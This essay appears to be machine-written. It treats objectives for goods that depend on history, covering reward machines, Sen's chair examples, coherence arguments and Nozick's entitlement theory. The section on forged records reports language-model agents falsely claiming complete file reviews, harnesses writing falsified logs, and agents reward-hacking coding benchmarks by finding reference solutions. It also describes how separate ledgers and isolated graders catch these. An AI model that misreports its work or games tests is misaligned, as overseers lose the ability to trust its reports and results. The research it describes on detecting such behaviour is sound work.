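# Objectives for goods that depend on how an outcome came about

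## End states, histories and shortcuts

Some goods depend on how they came about as well as on what they are. If one person climbs to the summit of Mount Everest and another gets there by helicopter, most people would credit only the climber with an achievement. In *Featured Philosop-her*, the philosopher Gwen Bradford (2016) uses this contrast to explain achievements, defining them as difficult and competent processes that end in a product. The product may have no value of its own. Bradford argues that being on top of a mountain has none, so whatever is valuable about the climber's position comes from the climb.

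Property, fair procedure and friendship all raise the same issue, as does much of the work that people now hand to software agents. It becomes a practical problem when someone has to write a goal down precisely. The simplest way is to describe the state of the world that counts as success, and both people on the summit fully meet a goal of that kind.

### One end state, two histories

A *state* is a description of the world, or of the part of it that matters for some task, at one moment. An agent in state s₀ takes an action a₀, the world moves to state s₁, and so on until the course of action is over in state s_T. The whole sequence is a *history*:

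h = (s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …, s_T)

The survey *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (Boutilier, Dean and Hanks, 2011) uses "history" and "trajectory" interchangeably, and machine-learning papers mostly use "trajectory". The last entry in a history, s_T, is the *end state*, which describes the world when everything is over but not what happened before.

An *end-state objective* is a scoring rule u(s_T) that depends only on the end state. A *utility over histories* is a scoring rule U(h) that depends on the whole sequence. Suppose the state records only who is on the summit. The climb and the helicopter flight are different histories, but they end in the same s_T, so u scores them equally. Choosing different values for u, training the agent more or improving its search for plans cannot change this. If climbing is any harder or riskier, an agent that maximises u will take the helicopter. The flight is a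 *shortcut*, a history that produces what the objective scores but lacks the good that the objective was meant to secure.

In *Consequentialism & corrigibility*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes compares two goals for an AI system. The system could satisfy "humans will ultimately be in control" by taking power from people now and returning it much later. That would violate "humans will remain in control". Byrnes argues that no ranking of states at some distant time can express this second goal, because it is a condition on the whole period until then.

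U(h) can handle both cases. It can give the climb 1 and the flight 0, or give a lower score to any history with a gap in human control. But Byrnes reports an observation by Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, that any behaviour is optimal under some utility function over histories. For example, a restaurant customer might repeatedly pay a cent to swap a pineapple pizza for a mushroom one, then another cent to swap back. This wastes money if the customer cares about which pizza ends up on the table, but not if the customer enjoys making the waiter run. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes the problem this creates for inferring goals from behaviour. If a shopper buys ten apples and then two oranges, a taste for apples would explain the purchases, but so would a degenerate utility function that assigns 1 to exactly that sequence. Moving from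 u to U therefore makes it possible to state the right objective but doesn't help much in finding it.

### Storing the past in the state

The obvious repair is to keep the objective and add a record of how the person got there to the state s_T, so that u(s_T) can score the two arrivals differently. Planning researchers have used this device for decades. In *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards*, Gaon and Brafman (2019) describe a robot that should earn a reward for serving food only if someone's hands were washed earlier and have stayed clean since. Adding a variable for "hands clean" makes the current state enough to determine the reward, and Gaon and Brafman hold that some such addition is always possible outside pathological cases. At the extreme, the state can contain the entire history h, and u of that state equals U(h).

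Whether end states can represent such goods depends on what "state" can include. If it can include the past, they trivially can, but the objective is then no longer an end-state objective in the strict sense above. The interesting question is what drawbacks including the past has.

Storing the full history is impractical, because a world with k possible states allows kⁿ state sequences in n steps from a known starting point. Ten possible positions on a mountain, logged every hour for five days, give 10¹²⁰ sequences. But few goals need the whole log. In *Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards*, Thiébaux, Gretton and colleagues (2011) consider a reward given only the first time an agent reaches some goal. One extra bit recording whether the goal has already been reached is enough, and it turns their two-state example into a four-state one. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives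 with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) studies how to combine several objectives that discount the future at different rates, and replaces the exponentially large log with a single running number per objective.

Toro Icarte and colleagues introduced a general form of this idea, the *reward machine*, in 2018. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) describes it as a small automaton that summarises the part of the past relevant to reward. For the summit, the machine needs three states: "unaided so far", "aided" and "finished". Boarding a helicopter moves it from "unaided so far" to "aided", where it stays. Reaching the top moves it from "unaided so far" to "finished" and gives the reward.

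This takes little memory, but someone has to decide what counts as aid. Thiébaux and colleagues warn that building the enlarged state by hand can be very difficult, and mountaineering illustrates the problem. On Manaslu in 2023, a helicopter dropped several Sherpas at Camp 2, and they fixed ropes down the mountain for a climber coming up from base camp. The climber did not fly past any part of the route, so whether the ascent was unaided depends on whether ropes, bottled oxygen and having others carry the tents count as aid. Someone has to think of every such feature in advance, and each further yes-or-no feature doubles the number of states, so ten of them multiply it by 1,024.

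### A flag that the agent can write

The second problem is worse. Suppose the state includes a flag for "climbed unaided", and the objective assigns 1 to being on the summit with the flag set and 0 otherwise. If the agent can write to the flag, it can fly to the summit, set the flag and score 1 without climbing.

| History | Position only | Position and flag | True history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climb | 1 | 1 | 1 |
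| Fly | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Fly, then set the flag | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose the climb succeeds 30% of the time and the flight 95% of the time. Under the flag rule, the expected score is 0.3 for climbing, 0 for flying without forging the flag, and 0.95 for flying with a forged flag. This removes the old shortcut but opens a new one that takes only one extra action. The repair works only if the agent can't set the flag without climbing.

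The forgery doesn't affect the last column because that column takes the true history as its input. But anyone who has to compute a score for either objective has only records to work from. Position records can also be false, but a judge who doubts that someone is on the summit can go and look. A judge can't observe the past directly and has to infer it from the traces it left, which a capable agent may be able to alter.

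Software agents already produce records of this sort, and these are often false. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked twelve language models to review collections of files and compared each final report with the log of what the agent had opened. They counted a file as covered if the agent had been shown even one line unique to it. The agents still left at least one file uncovered in 67.9% of runs, and in 80.4% of those runs the report claimed a complete review or failed to mention the gap. Nothing in the prompts encouraged lying. An agent that resumes a long task starts from the progress notes of earlier sessions, so false entries can carry over into later ones. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) recommends that such notes store each outcome with its evidence and list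 unfinished checks separately.

Smyth and colleagues could catch the false reports because they had the log. But the log can be false too. The *harness*, the program that runs a language model as an agent and calls tools on its behalf, usually writes it. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested the most natural protection, a cryptographic seal that reveals any later change to the log. The researchers made one harness write false logs while it ran, leaving out a reply in 14 runs and inventing a sentence in another 14. The seal verified on all 28, because it proves only that nobody has changed the log since it was written. Careful reading was unreliable too. The best model examiners noticed about half of the alterations that the researchers had made to a set of records, and a panel of human annotators noticed 37%.

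Dai and colleagues did succeed with a second writer, which kept a separate ledger at the points where the harness must call the model or act on its environment. They then compared the two accounts in both directions. On one set of runs, under rules fixed beforehand, this comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. On the mountain, the equivalent would be a tracker that the climber does not control. It would reveal a helicopter ride, since nobody climbs two thousand metres in ten minutes on foot. But it would not show who carried the pack, so the usefulness of an independent record also depends on what it records.

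### When the process is part of the good

How much a forged record matters depends on why people cared about the process. Malcai and Levine-Schnur, writing about law, contrast two fair procedures. When two people share a cake, one cuts and the other chooses, which is a good procedure because it tends to produce equal slices. When a coin toss decides which tennis player serves first, neither result is the correct one, and the result is fair because a fair toss produced it.

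The cake is a case of *instrumental dependence*, where the process matters only because it causes or indicates a good end state. The toss is a case of *constitutive dependence*, where the process is part of what makes the result good, so no later test of the result could replace it. The two can be distinguished by asking whether a perfect inspection of the end state would be enough to judge the outcome. Weighing the slices would settle any dispute about the cake, however it was cut, but no examination of the player at the baseline would show whether the toss was rigged.

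The same history can matter instrumentally to one person and constitutively to another. A mountain school that hires guides values unaided ascents as evidence of skill, and could ignore them if it could test the skill directly. The climber who wanted to climb Everest would accept no substitute for climbing it. In file review, the history matters instrumentally. Smyth and colleagues found that agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that covered every file, and those missed defects are the reason to care whether the agent opened the files. A designer can look for a better test of the result in an instrumental case, but not in a constitutive one, where a forged record leaves the person who relies on it with nothing of what they wanted.

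Constitutive dependence is hard to reconcile with an old assumption in ethics. Kagan (1998) writes in *Rethinking intrinsic value* that the dominant tradition takes a thing's intrinsic value to depend solely on its intrinsic properties. Having been reached by climbing is not an intrinsic property of being on a summit. Kagan argues for leaving open that relational properties sometimes count. A defender of the tradition can reply that the valuable thing was the whole climb, not standing on top. That may be right, but the objective would then have to score the climb, which is a history, so an end-state objective would still be inadequate.

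### Policies, rewards and reward hacking

An agent usually follows a *policy*, a rule for what to do in every situation, including those that never arise, rather than choosing a single history in advance. The policy and the environment together give each possible history a probability, and the value of a policy is the average of U(h) weighted by those probabilities. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) accordingly treats goals as preferences over probability distributions on histories. The actual history does not include what the policy would have done in situations that never arose. This matters for goods such as a friend's loyalty, which depends partly on whether the friend would have deserted you in other circumstances.

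In *reinforcement learning*, which trains an agent by trial and reward, designers usually assign a number R(s_t, a_t) to each step and add the numbers up instead of writing out U(h) as a table of histories. The sum covers the whole history, but each reward depends only on the current state and action. Such a reward is called a *Markov reward*. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that Markov rewards cannot easily express the wish to keep a promise unless the state already records that someone made one. Some tasks that sound simple, such as always walking in the same direction, cannot be expressed with any Markov reward unless the agent has extra memory.

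*Reward hacking* is earning high reward through behaviour that the designer did not want. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) describes it as a policy exploiting omissions or artefacts in the measured objective without improving the intended outcome. The forged flag is an example, and there are real ones in current systems. In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) audited the histories behind passing scores on tests of software agents. On one programming benchmark, they found confirmed hacking on 73% of the tasks in their sample that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had passed. A common method was to find the reference solution in the project's stored change history. The rate was 11% for the later Fable 5.1 and zero for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, but test conditions differed, so these figures are a poor basis for ranking the models. The *Beam Model Technical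 Report* (2026) describes two countermeasures. The developers deleted the later change history, and they graded each submission in a separate environment so that changes the agent made to its own surroundings could not affect the grader.

### Three alternatives and three questions

There are three main alternatives to scoring the end state. A *utility over histories* scores the whole sequence of events, so it can rank two histories differently even if they end the same way. A *process-based reward* scores the individual steps taken towards a result, whereas an *outcome-based reward* scores only the final result. A *counterfactual objective* compares what happened with what would have happened under another action.

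Any of these can fail for a good like the climb, and three questions identify most of the failures. The first is whether the objective gives the good history and the shortcut different scores. The position rule doesn't, and nothing done afterwards can fix that. The second is whether an agent can fake the favoured history, as with the forged flag, or manufacture it. Manufacturing is subtler because the record is then true. For example, an agent rewarded for rescuing stranded climbers could strand some first. The third is how much work it takes to specify and check the objective. For the summit, this means deciding whether ropes, oxygen and porters are allowed, then checking the climb with a tracker or a witness whose account the climber cannot edit.

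## The comfortable chair: when choosing is part of the outcome

A process can matter even when it takes only a second. In *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (1997), the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen describes a guest who arrives at a garden party and quickly spots the most comfortable chair. The guest would be delighted if a bossy host insisted they take it, but otherwise walks past it and chooses a less comfortable one. In another of Sen's examples, someone prefers mangoes to apples but won't take the last mango from the basket, yet is very pleased when another person forces it on them.

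If an end state is just who sits where, no objective u over end states fits this guest. Let x be the end state in which the guest has the comfortable chair, and y the one in which the guest has a plain chair. When the host assigns the seats, the guest prefers x to y, which requires u(x) > u(y). When the guest chooses, the guest picks y although x is available, which requires u(y) ≥ u(x) and so contradicts the first condition.

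Sen's answer is that the guest ranks both who sits where and how the seating came about. A *culmination outcome* is the end state, in the sense of the last section, once the choosing is over. Here it is who sits where. A *comprehensive outcome* is the culmination outcome together with the process that led to it, including who chose and from what options. Suppose the guest gives 3 to getting the comfortable chair from the host, 2 to choosing a plain chair, and 1 to choosing the comfortable one. These numbers fit everything the guest does, so the guest is maximising after all.

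The guest's ranking of seats is *chooser-dependent*, because the order of x and y changes with who chooses. The reluctance to take the last mango is also *menu-dependent*, because it changes with the set of options.

A comprehensive outcome includes how a result came about, but a list of states and actions may leave out part of that history. Qizilbash (2021), in *On “Consequentialism” and the Capability Approach*, discusses Sen's comparison of a person who is fasting with one who is starving. Both are badly nourished and neither has eaten. They differ in whether they could have eaten, so a log of what each person did would also have to include what food was available to them.

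The comparison comes from Sen's capability approach, which judges people's lives partly by what they are able to do and be. Qizilbash shows that the word "outcome" has caused much confusion in discussions of this approach. The economist Kotaro Suzumura wrote in 2000 that Sen was still working within consequentialism, and later that Sen's approach had a non-consequentialist basis. If consequentialism means using only information about outcomes, either description can be right, depending on whether "outcomes" means culmination outcomes or comprehensive ones.

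A guest who gives a score of 3 to receiving the chair from the host also has a reason to stand beside it looking tired until the host insists that the guest take it. The record would then be true, since the host did choose. Whether this counts as a shortcut depends on why the guest held back.

### One mango or two

Menu dependence breaks one of the standard tests of consistent choice. Suppose a basket holds two mangoes and an apple, and the guest takes a mango. At the next party the basket holds one mango and an apple, and the guest takes the apple.

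Call the larger set of options T and the smaller one S. If S is part of T, *contraction consistency*, which Sen calls Property α, requires someone who chooses an option from T to choose it from S too, whenever S contains it. Elsewhere Sen compares it to sport: if the world champion comes from Pakistan, that player must also be the champion of Pakistan. The guest violates this requirement by choosing the mango from T but not from S.

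The violation disappears once the description of each option includes what it leaves for other people.

| Option, described more fully | Score | Available with two mangoes | Available with one mango |
|---|---|---|---|
| A mango, leaving one for others | 3 | Yes | No |
| An apple | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| The last mango | 1 | No | Yes |

The guest takes the best available option each time. The mango in the first basket and the mango in the second are now different options, so contraction consistency does not apply to them.

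The new description still rules out some choices. If a third basket holds three mangoes and an apple, the guest faces the same two kinds of option as with two mangoes, so consistency requires taking a mango again.

Redescribing the options can go too far, though. If we described each option by the exact basket it came from, so that "a mango from a basket of two" and "a mango from a basket of three" were different things, no option would ever appear on two menus, and nobody could violate contraction consistency. A guest who chose fruit by throwing dice would satisfy it just as a considerate guest would, so the condition would no longer test anything.

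### Four reasons for leaving the chair alone

Sen gives four explanations of why a guest might hold back, and they have different implications for an objective.

One explanation is reputation, since the guest may expect to gain later from being known as considerate. This is instrumental dependence, and a description of the end state would include those benefits if it covered a late enough time. The explanation also predicts that the guest will take the chair at a party full of strangers.

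Dashing for the best seat may also directly affect the guest's welfare, since other people may stare and spoil the comfort. This reason too is mostly instrumental, because any other way of avoiding the stares would do just as well. But the unpleasantness happens during the party and may be over by the end, so an objective that evaluates only the final moment could miss it. The reason is also less clearly instrumental if the guest feels guilty, because guilt presupposes that grabbing the chair was wrong, and a pill that removed the guilt would not make it right.

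The third explanation is a moral commitment, since the guest may think it wrong to take the best chair and cut the others out. This objection is to taking the chair, so its dependence on how the guest got the chair is constitutive. A guest concerned only with the others' comfort, which a score for the final seating plan could represent, would be sorry, or at least torn, when the host handed over the chair, because somebody else would still go without it. Sen's guest is delighted to be given the chair, and inspecting the seats afterwards would not reveal whether the guest had taken it or received it.

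Finally, the guest may be following a convention of proper behaviour without thinking about reputation, welfare or ethics. The convention may have spread because it prevents quarrels, which would make it instrumental for the group, but the guest isn't using it as a means to anything.

Reputation and the direct effect on welfare are instrumental reasons, while the moral commitment and, for the person who has it, the habit of following a convention are not. If the hovering guest is worried about reputation, manoeuvring the host into offering the chair solves the problem as long as nobody notices. But if the guest thinks it wrong to push ahead of others, manoeuvring doesn't solve it, because it is still a way of pushing ahead, even if a more polite one.

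Sen also considers a guest who treats good manners as a constraint, first ruling out the chairs that manners forbid and then taking the most comfortable of the rest. Sen shows that this guest's choices can be identical to those of someone who maximises a menu-dependent preference, so an observer at one party could not tell which account was correct. The choices can differ if the other chairs are bad enough. A guest who trades manners against comfort at some finite rate will then take the forbidden chair, while a guest under a strict constraint will stand.

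### What people pay to decide for themselves

Choosing makes a good result worse at the garden party, but it can also make a result better, and economists have tried to measure by how much. This is difficult because people usually have an ordinary reason to want control, which is that they expect to get more of what they want. A manager who refuses to delegate may value deciding itself, or may just think the staff will do a bad job.

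Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, separated the two motives with a two-part experiment. In the first part, participants were paired as principal and agent. Whoever held the decision right picked one of two projects and decided how much effort to put into it. More effort made success more likely but cost money. The principal started with the right and, before learning the agent's effort, named the lowest effort for which they would hand it over. If the agent's effort reached that minimum, the agent decided. Otherwise the principal did.

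At the minimum, the principal is indifferent between keeping control and giving it up, and each option is a gamble with known chances and payoffs. In the second part, the experimenters presented the two gambles again as lotteries, with no project to choose and no decision right attached, and measured the certain sum that each principal valued as much as each lottery. The two sums should be equal for a principal who cares only about money. If the delegation lottery was worth more, the principal had been giving up the difference to keep the right to decide.

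In an invented example, both people would pick the same project, which pays the principal 180 points if it succeeds and 80 if it fails. A principal who keeps control makes an effort that costs 20 points and gives a 60% chance of success, so the average payoff is 0.6 × 180 + 0.4 × 80 − 20 = 120. If the agent does the work, the principal saves the 20 points, so a 40% chance of success gives the same average payoff. Suppose the principal will delegate only if the agent's chance of success is at least 60%. At that minimum, delegating pays 140 on average. The principal treats 120 with control as equal to 140 without it, and so values control at 20 points, or about 17% of the average payoff from keeping it.

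In the real experiment, the lottery from delegating was worth 16.7% more on average than the lottery from keeping control. A large majority of the participants valued the decision right beyond what it earned them. This result is convincing because the second part of the experiment asked each person to value the lotteries directly. A principal who dislikes risk dislikes it in both parts, so the comparison takes that attitude into account. The experiment doesn't show which feature of control people valued, since some may have enjoyed deciding and others may have disliked having their income depend on someone else's decision.

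This result creates a practical problem for objectives. If an adviser takes over a client's decisions and raises the client's payoff by 10%, a score based only on payoffs goes up. But a client who resembles the average principal would rather have kept the decisions and the smaller payoff. A fixed bonus for every decision left to the client wouldn't fix this well, because the adviser could earn it by inventing trivial decisions. The bonus would have to be limited to decisions the client cares about making, and somebody would have to find out which those are.

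### The customer who keeps swapping pizzas

The guest's and the principal's choices both make sense once the process counts as part of the outcome. The worry is that anyone's choices would, because it is hard to say who couldn't be a maximiser if a guest who turns down a better chair can be one.

The usual test case is a restaurant customer. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, an introductory essay on decision theory, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2017) imagines someone who prefers onion to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. The customer is about to get a mushroom slice and pays a cent to have pineapple instead. The waiter then offers to swap the pineapple for onion, and later the onion for mushroom, both at no charge. The customer accepts each time and ends up with the original slice and one cent less. Yudkowsky calls this self-defeating.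 It is a *dominated strategy*, meaning that some other strategy, in this case keeping the mushroom slice and the cent, does strictly better.

Arguments of this kind are called *coherence arguments*. They start from the idea that an agent shouldn't throw away things it wants, and conclude that the agent must act as if it had consistent preferences, or even a utility function. They don't determine what the agent should want, since any consistent order of the three toppings would stop the loop.

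Even people who agree to judge by results dispute how far the arguments reach. *There are no coherence theorems* denies that the theorems usually cited show that an agent must maximise expected utility or else risk dominated strategies. Incomplete preferences are one reason for doubt. Suppose a customer likes olives but has no preference between onion and mushroom, even when the mushroom comes with free olives. This customer might swap mushroom with olives for onion, then onion for plain mushroom, and end up worse off. The customer can prevent this by refusing anything worse than an option already given up, without ever deciding how onion compares with mushroom. Sen would accept this, since, as Qizilbash explains, Sen's maximiser only has to pick an option that is not worse than any other available option. The rule does require the customer to remember what has happened, so here attention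 to history keeps the customer from ending up worse off.

A more general objection is Rohin Shah's 2018 observation that any behaviour maximises some utility over histories. To prove this, let π be the agent's policy, which may depend on the whole history so far, and define U(h) as the number of steps in h at which the agent did what π prescribes. An agent that follows π for T steps scores T, the highest possible score. If disobeying π could make the history longer, the count should stop permanently at the first disobedience, so that the extra steps earn nothing. The proof applies to the pizza customer, a chess champion and a coin-tosser.

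The function in the proof is obviously a trick. Byrnes's customer is harder to dismiss, because this customer has a motive for paying for swaps, which is to make the waiter run. At a cent a swap, thirty trips to the kitchen cost thirty cents, a low price for the entertainment. Yudkowsky's verdict relied on the assumption that the customer cares about which pizza arrives, which Byrnes drops.

Yudkowsky's customer was self-defeating, because the customer announced three preferences about toppings and Yudkowsky judges the swaps by what people have said they want. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, similarly argues against Shah that coherence is a relation between what an agent does and the preferences it actually has. An agent isn't coherent just because some other preferences would fit its behaviour. Someone who wants dinner and keeps paying for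 swaps that lead back to where they started is failing, even if someone who loves to see waiters run would do the same. On this view such an agent also has a reason to change, because it is losing by its own standards. Richard Ngo's *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019) mostly agrees with Shah but treats the issue as more complicated. Ngo later added a note at the top saying he was no longer confident in the two definitions he had used.

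Shah's proof is about what an observer can infer from behaviour alone, whereas Grace's reply is about whether the agent is doing well, which depends on facts about its preferences that can't be inferred from its behaviour.

Yudkowsky also discusses a case with more at stake than a few cents. An experiment from 2000 described a hospital administrator called Robert, who could spend a million dollars on a liver transplant for a five-year-old or on the hospital's other needs. Most participants were angry with Robert for even considering the question. Their anger was about the deliberation, since he could have reached the same budget without hesitating, so it reflected a recognisable preference over histories. But in Yudkowsky's extended version, ten thousand dollars of hygiene training for nurses saves an expected hundred lives. If a hospital could justify any budget by saying "we value never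 having made the comparison", nobody could criticise it for paying for the transplant and skipping the training.

### When a difference is worth recording

In *Weighing Goods* (1991), the philosopher John Broome proposes a rule for deciding how finely to describe outcomes. Two outcomes count as different if and only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other.

Broome's own example is a traveller, Maurice. Offered Rome or mountaineering, Maurice picks Rome, because mountains are frightening. Offered Rome or staying at home, he stays at home, because sightseeing is dull. Offered mountaineering or staying at home, he goes mountaineering, because staying at home would be cowardly. This looks like the pizza loop. Maurice can reply that staying at home after turning down the mountains is a different outcome from staying at home after turning down Rome, since only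 the first is cowardly. Under Broome's rule, the reply succeeds if it is rational to care about that difference. If it isn't, the two are the same outcome and Maurice's preferences really are circular.

The rule handles the mangoes well. Taking the last one deprives the next person of any choice, which is a sensible thing to care about, so the table should list "the last mango" as a separate outcome. Whether the basket held three mangoes or two makes no such difference, so the table doesn't need a label for it. Under the same rule, a pizza customer has no defence if their only argument is that a mushroom slice after three swaps is a different thing from a mushroom slice after none.

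Byrnes's customer makes a waiter run for fun. This is unkind, but enjoying something is an ordinary reason to prefer it, and Broome's rule is about rational preference rather than good character. Under that rule, the customer is probably not inconsistent. That seems correct, because the customer's fault is cruelty.

The obvious objection is that the rule needs a prior judgement about what it is rational to care about. Many decision theorists, following David Hume, think that no preference is irrational in itself and that reason only requires preferences to be consistent with one another. On that view people may care about any difference between outcomes, so every difference goes into the description and consistency again rules nothing out. Broome accepts this but argues that it is a problem for the Humeans, because conditions such as transitivity, which forbids preferences that go in a circle,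 constrain us only if there are also some limits on what it makes sense to prefer. People who write objectives have to make this judgement too. For the chair, somebody has to decide that who chose it matters and that the colour of the chosen cushion doesn't, because theorems about consistency can't settle that.

Another reply limits how complicated the utility function may be. Suppose the waiter makes thirty offers in an evening and the customer accepts or refuses each one. There are 2³⁰ possible evenings, about a billion. A function that gives 1 to exactly one of them has to specify thirty separate answers, so it is as long as the list of answers it was meant to explain. "Two cents' worth of pleasure for each trip the waiter makes, minus the price" is just as short for three thousand offers as for thirty. As the number of offers grows, a limit on length soon rules out the function that picks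 out a single evening, but still allows the one that values the waiter's trips.

Length is a crude filter, however. A customer who refuses everything fits the very short rule "one point for each refusal", which doesn't explain the refusals. Real manners need a long function because each exception adds to it. The guest may take the comfortable chair after a knee operation, when everyone else has sat down, or when refusing would offend the host. A limit tight enough to exclude every silly function would also exclude the one that describes the guest. Simplicity also depends on the vocabulary. For example, "the last mango" is a short phrase only because the language already has a word for "last".

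### Fitting, predicting and guiding

The emptiness objection is strongest against the bare statement that someone maximises some utility over histories. That statement is compatible with anything the person might do, so it predicts nothing. It also gives an agent no guidance, because any action would maximise some such utility.

A particular utility function, however, can be tested. If Byrnes's customer gets two cents' worth of pleasure from each trip the waiter makes to the kitchen, the customer will accept a swap at one cent and refuse one at three. The customer will also pay to exchange a mushroom slice for an identical one, but will lose interest if the waiter brings the pizzas on a trolley and can make the swaps without walking. Someone who wants a particular topping would do none of this. The two customers would look the same to an observer who watched only the original evening, but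 the observer could tell them apart by changing the price or bringing in the trolley.

The same method works at the garden party, where the test is to leave a guest alone in the garden. A guest who avoids the comfortable chair because of reputation or stares will sit in it once nobody is watching. A guest with a moral commitment may still hesitate if others are due to arrive. These tests take effort and require somebody to control the situation, which is why a single record of past choices is a weak basis for working out what a person values.

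Someone who writes an objective is in a better position than someone who infers one, because the writer picks one U(h), and the fact that other functions would justify other behaviour is no objection to that choice. But the writer has to accept worse results. As Byrnes points out, an agent that cares only about future states will be better at bringing them about than an agent that also cares about something else, such as humans staying in control along the way. Similarly, the well-mannered guest usually ends up in a worse chair than the guest who grabs, and a score based only on the chair will always count that as a failure.

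## Wilt Chamberlain's fortune: when justice depends on past transfers

The events of a few seconds determine whether the guest took the comfortable chair or received it, but whether a family justly owns its house may depend on every sale, gift and seizure since people first settled the land. In *Distributive Justice* (1974), a chapter of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, the American philosopher Robert Nozick argues that all justice in property depends on history in this way.

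Nozick's opponents hold *end-state principles*, which judge a distribution only by who has how much. Utilitarians who want the largest total and egalitarians who want the smallest gaps both hold principles of this kind. Suppose Ann has ten coins and Ben has five, and a day later Ben has ten and Ann has five. Nozick calls these distributions *structurally identical*, because they differ only in who holds which amount. No end-state principle can rank one above the other, but a *historical principle* can, depending on whether Ann gave Ben the five coins or Ben took them at knifepoint.

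The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy* uses three possible distributions of income among A, B and C to illustrate what end-state principles leave out.

| Distribution | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 12 | 10 | 9 | 31 |
| Y | 4 | 22 | 13 | 39 |
| Z | 20 | 8 | 8 | 36 |

A rule that maximises total income selects Y. A rule that favours equality selects X, and so does the difference principle of the philosopher John Rawls, which selects the distribution whose lowest income is highest. But these incomes could have arisen as follows. In Y, B has enslaved A and employs C as overseer. In X, B and C still exploit A like a slave for one week a month. A is free only in Z, which none of the rules selects. A defender of end-state principles could respond by describing the present more fully, since slavery is a fact about the present. The stolen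 coins are a harder case, because a week after the robbery Ben's situation may look exactly like that of someone who received a gift.

### Three principles and a basketball player

Nozick's *entitlement theory* has three principles, though he doesn't spell out any of them. The principle of justice in acquisition covers how someone comes to own a thing that nobody owned before. The principle of justice in transfer covers how ownership passes between people, by sale or gift but not by fraud. The principle of rectification covers what to do when someone has violated either of the other two.

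In a world without injustice, the first two principles would be enough. People would be entitled to whatever they had justly acquired, or had justly received from someone entitled to it, and to nothing else. Nozick compares just transfers to valid steps in a proof, which lead from truths only to other truths. But he notes that a conclusion is true if someone could have deduced it validly from true premises, even if nobody did, whereas a thief isn't entitled to stolen money just because the victims could have given it as a present.

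Applying this definition requires only one bit of memory per holding, "justly held" or not, as long as a transfer preserves "justly held" status only when the giver held the item justly and the transfer was legitimate. A land registry keeps roughly this kind of record, and like the climber's flag, it is only as reliable as the people who can write to it.

A record of who held what and when is not enough to judge whether a transfer was legitimate. Nozick considers an end-state theorist who looks at a whole series of distributions, perhaps to give more now to people who had less earlier, and replies that this changes nothing. Ann's and Ben's holdings on the two days are the same whether Ann gave to Ben or Ben robbed her. A history h must therefore record actions as well as states, including whether Ann agreed to the transfer.

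Nozick's best-known argument concerns Wilt Chamberlain, then a basketball star. Nozick lets the reader pick any distribution they consider just, and calls it D1. Chamberlain signs a contract that gives him 25 cents from the price of each home ticket, which fans drop into a box with his name on it. A million people come during the season, so he collects $250,000 and has more than anyone else in the new distribution, D2. Because D1 was just, the fans were entitled to their quarters, and they chose to spend them on basketball rather than on sweets or a film. Everyone else still has the share that D1 gave them. Nozick asks how D2 could be unjust if D1 was just and nobody did anything wrong in getting from D1 to D2.

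Nozick also aims the argument at *patterned* principles, which require shares to vary with some natural feature of people, such as need or moral merit. Some of these are historical, since merit depends on what people have done. But if people can spend their shares as they like, their spending will break any such pattern. To keep the pattern, a government has to forbid some payments or keep taking the proceeds away. Nozick concludes that nobody can maintain a pattern without continuously interfering in people's lives, and later in the chapter he puts taxation of earnings from labour on a par with forced labour.

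### Objections to the argument

Rawls replies that the fans and Chamberlain never held their money free of tax. On his view, people are entitled to the income they earn over a lifetime under a public system of rules, and those rules include taxes that everyone can foresee. If a 70% tax takes $175,000 of Chamberlain's $250,000, he was never entitled to keep that part. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on Nozick counters that people's tastes and abilities change unpredictably, so a government that wants the worst off to do as well as possible must keep changing the rules and upsetting expectations. This is true, but most laws change from time to time, and an occasional change in tax rates is much milder than the constant interference Nozick describes.

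Another doubt is that the ticket sales may leave people who didn't buy tickets worse off. They have as many coins as before, but may now have to bid against a much richer man for a house. Rawls thought that small inequalities from fair exchanges can add up over time to large and unjust ones.

The philosopher G. A. Cohen questioned whether just steps always preserve justice. In his example, a rolling pin rolls out of one kitchen and down the hill into another, where a neighbour honestly mistakes it for one lost long ago. Nobody has acted unjustly, but the neighbour doesn't own the pin. The encyclopedia entry replies that Cohen misreads Nozick, for whom a just transfer has to confer ownership, not just avoid wrongdoing. It concedes that Nozick says little about what confers ownership. A score that only counts violations would count none in this history, so an objective based on it would leave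 the pin with the wrong person.

*Nozick, Need and Charity* objects more generally that Nozick makes us choose between entitlement and patterns as if they were the only options. History could be one of several things that matter. Someone could hold that Chamberlain has a claim to the money because of how he got it, and that sick people also have a claim to some of it because of their needs.

These objections challenge the libertarian conclusion but not the structural point that two distributions with the same profile can differ in justice because of how they arose. Nozick illustrates this point with a socialist who thinks workers are entitled to what they produce. If the owners of capital received what the workers should have, and the workers received the little that the owners should have, this socialist would still consider the distribution unjust, even though its profile matches the ideal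 one. Nozick thinks the socialist is right to look at history and wrong only about which histories create entitlements.

The libertarian conclusion is also harder to reach because almost all existing holdings have murder, plunder or fraud in their history. A thief can return a goat stolen yesterday, but if the theft happened 200 years ago, somebody has to estimate what the victim's descendants would have had without it. One bit per holding isn't enough information to do that. Nozick suggests that the best available remedy may be to tax groups that probably gained from past injustice and make rough payments to groups that probably lost. So someone who accepts his whole theory could still favour a lot of redistribution.

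### One violation to prevent five

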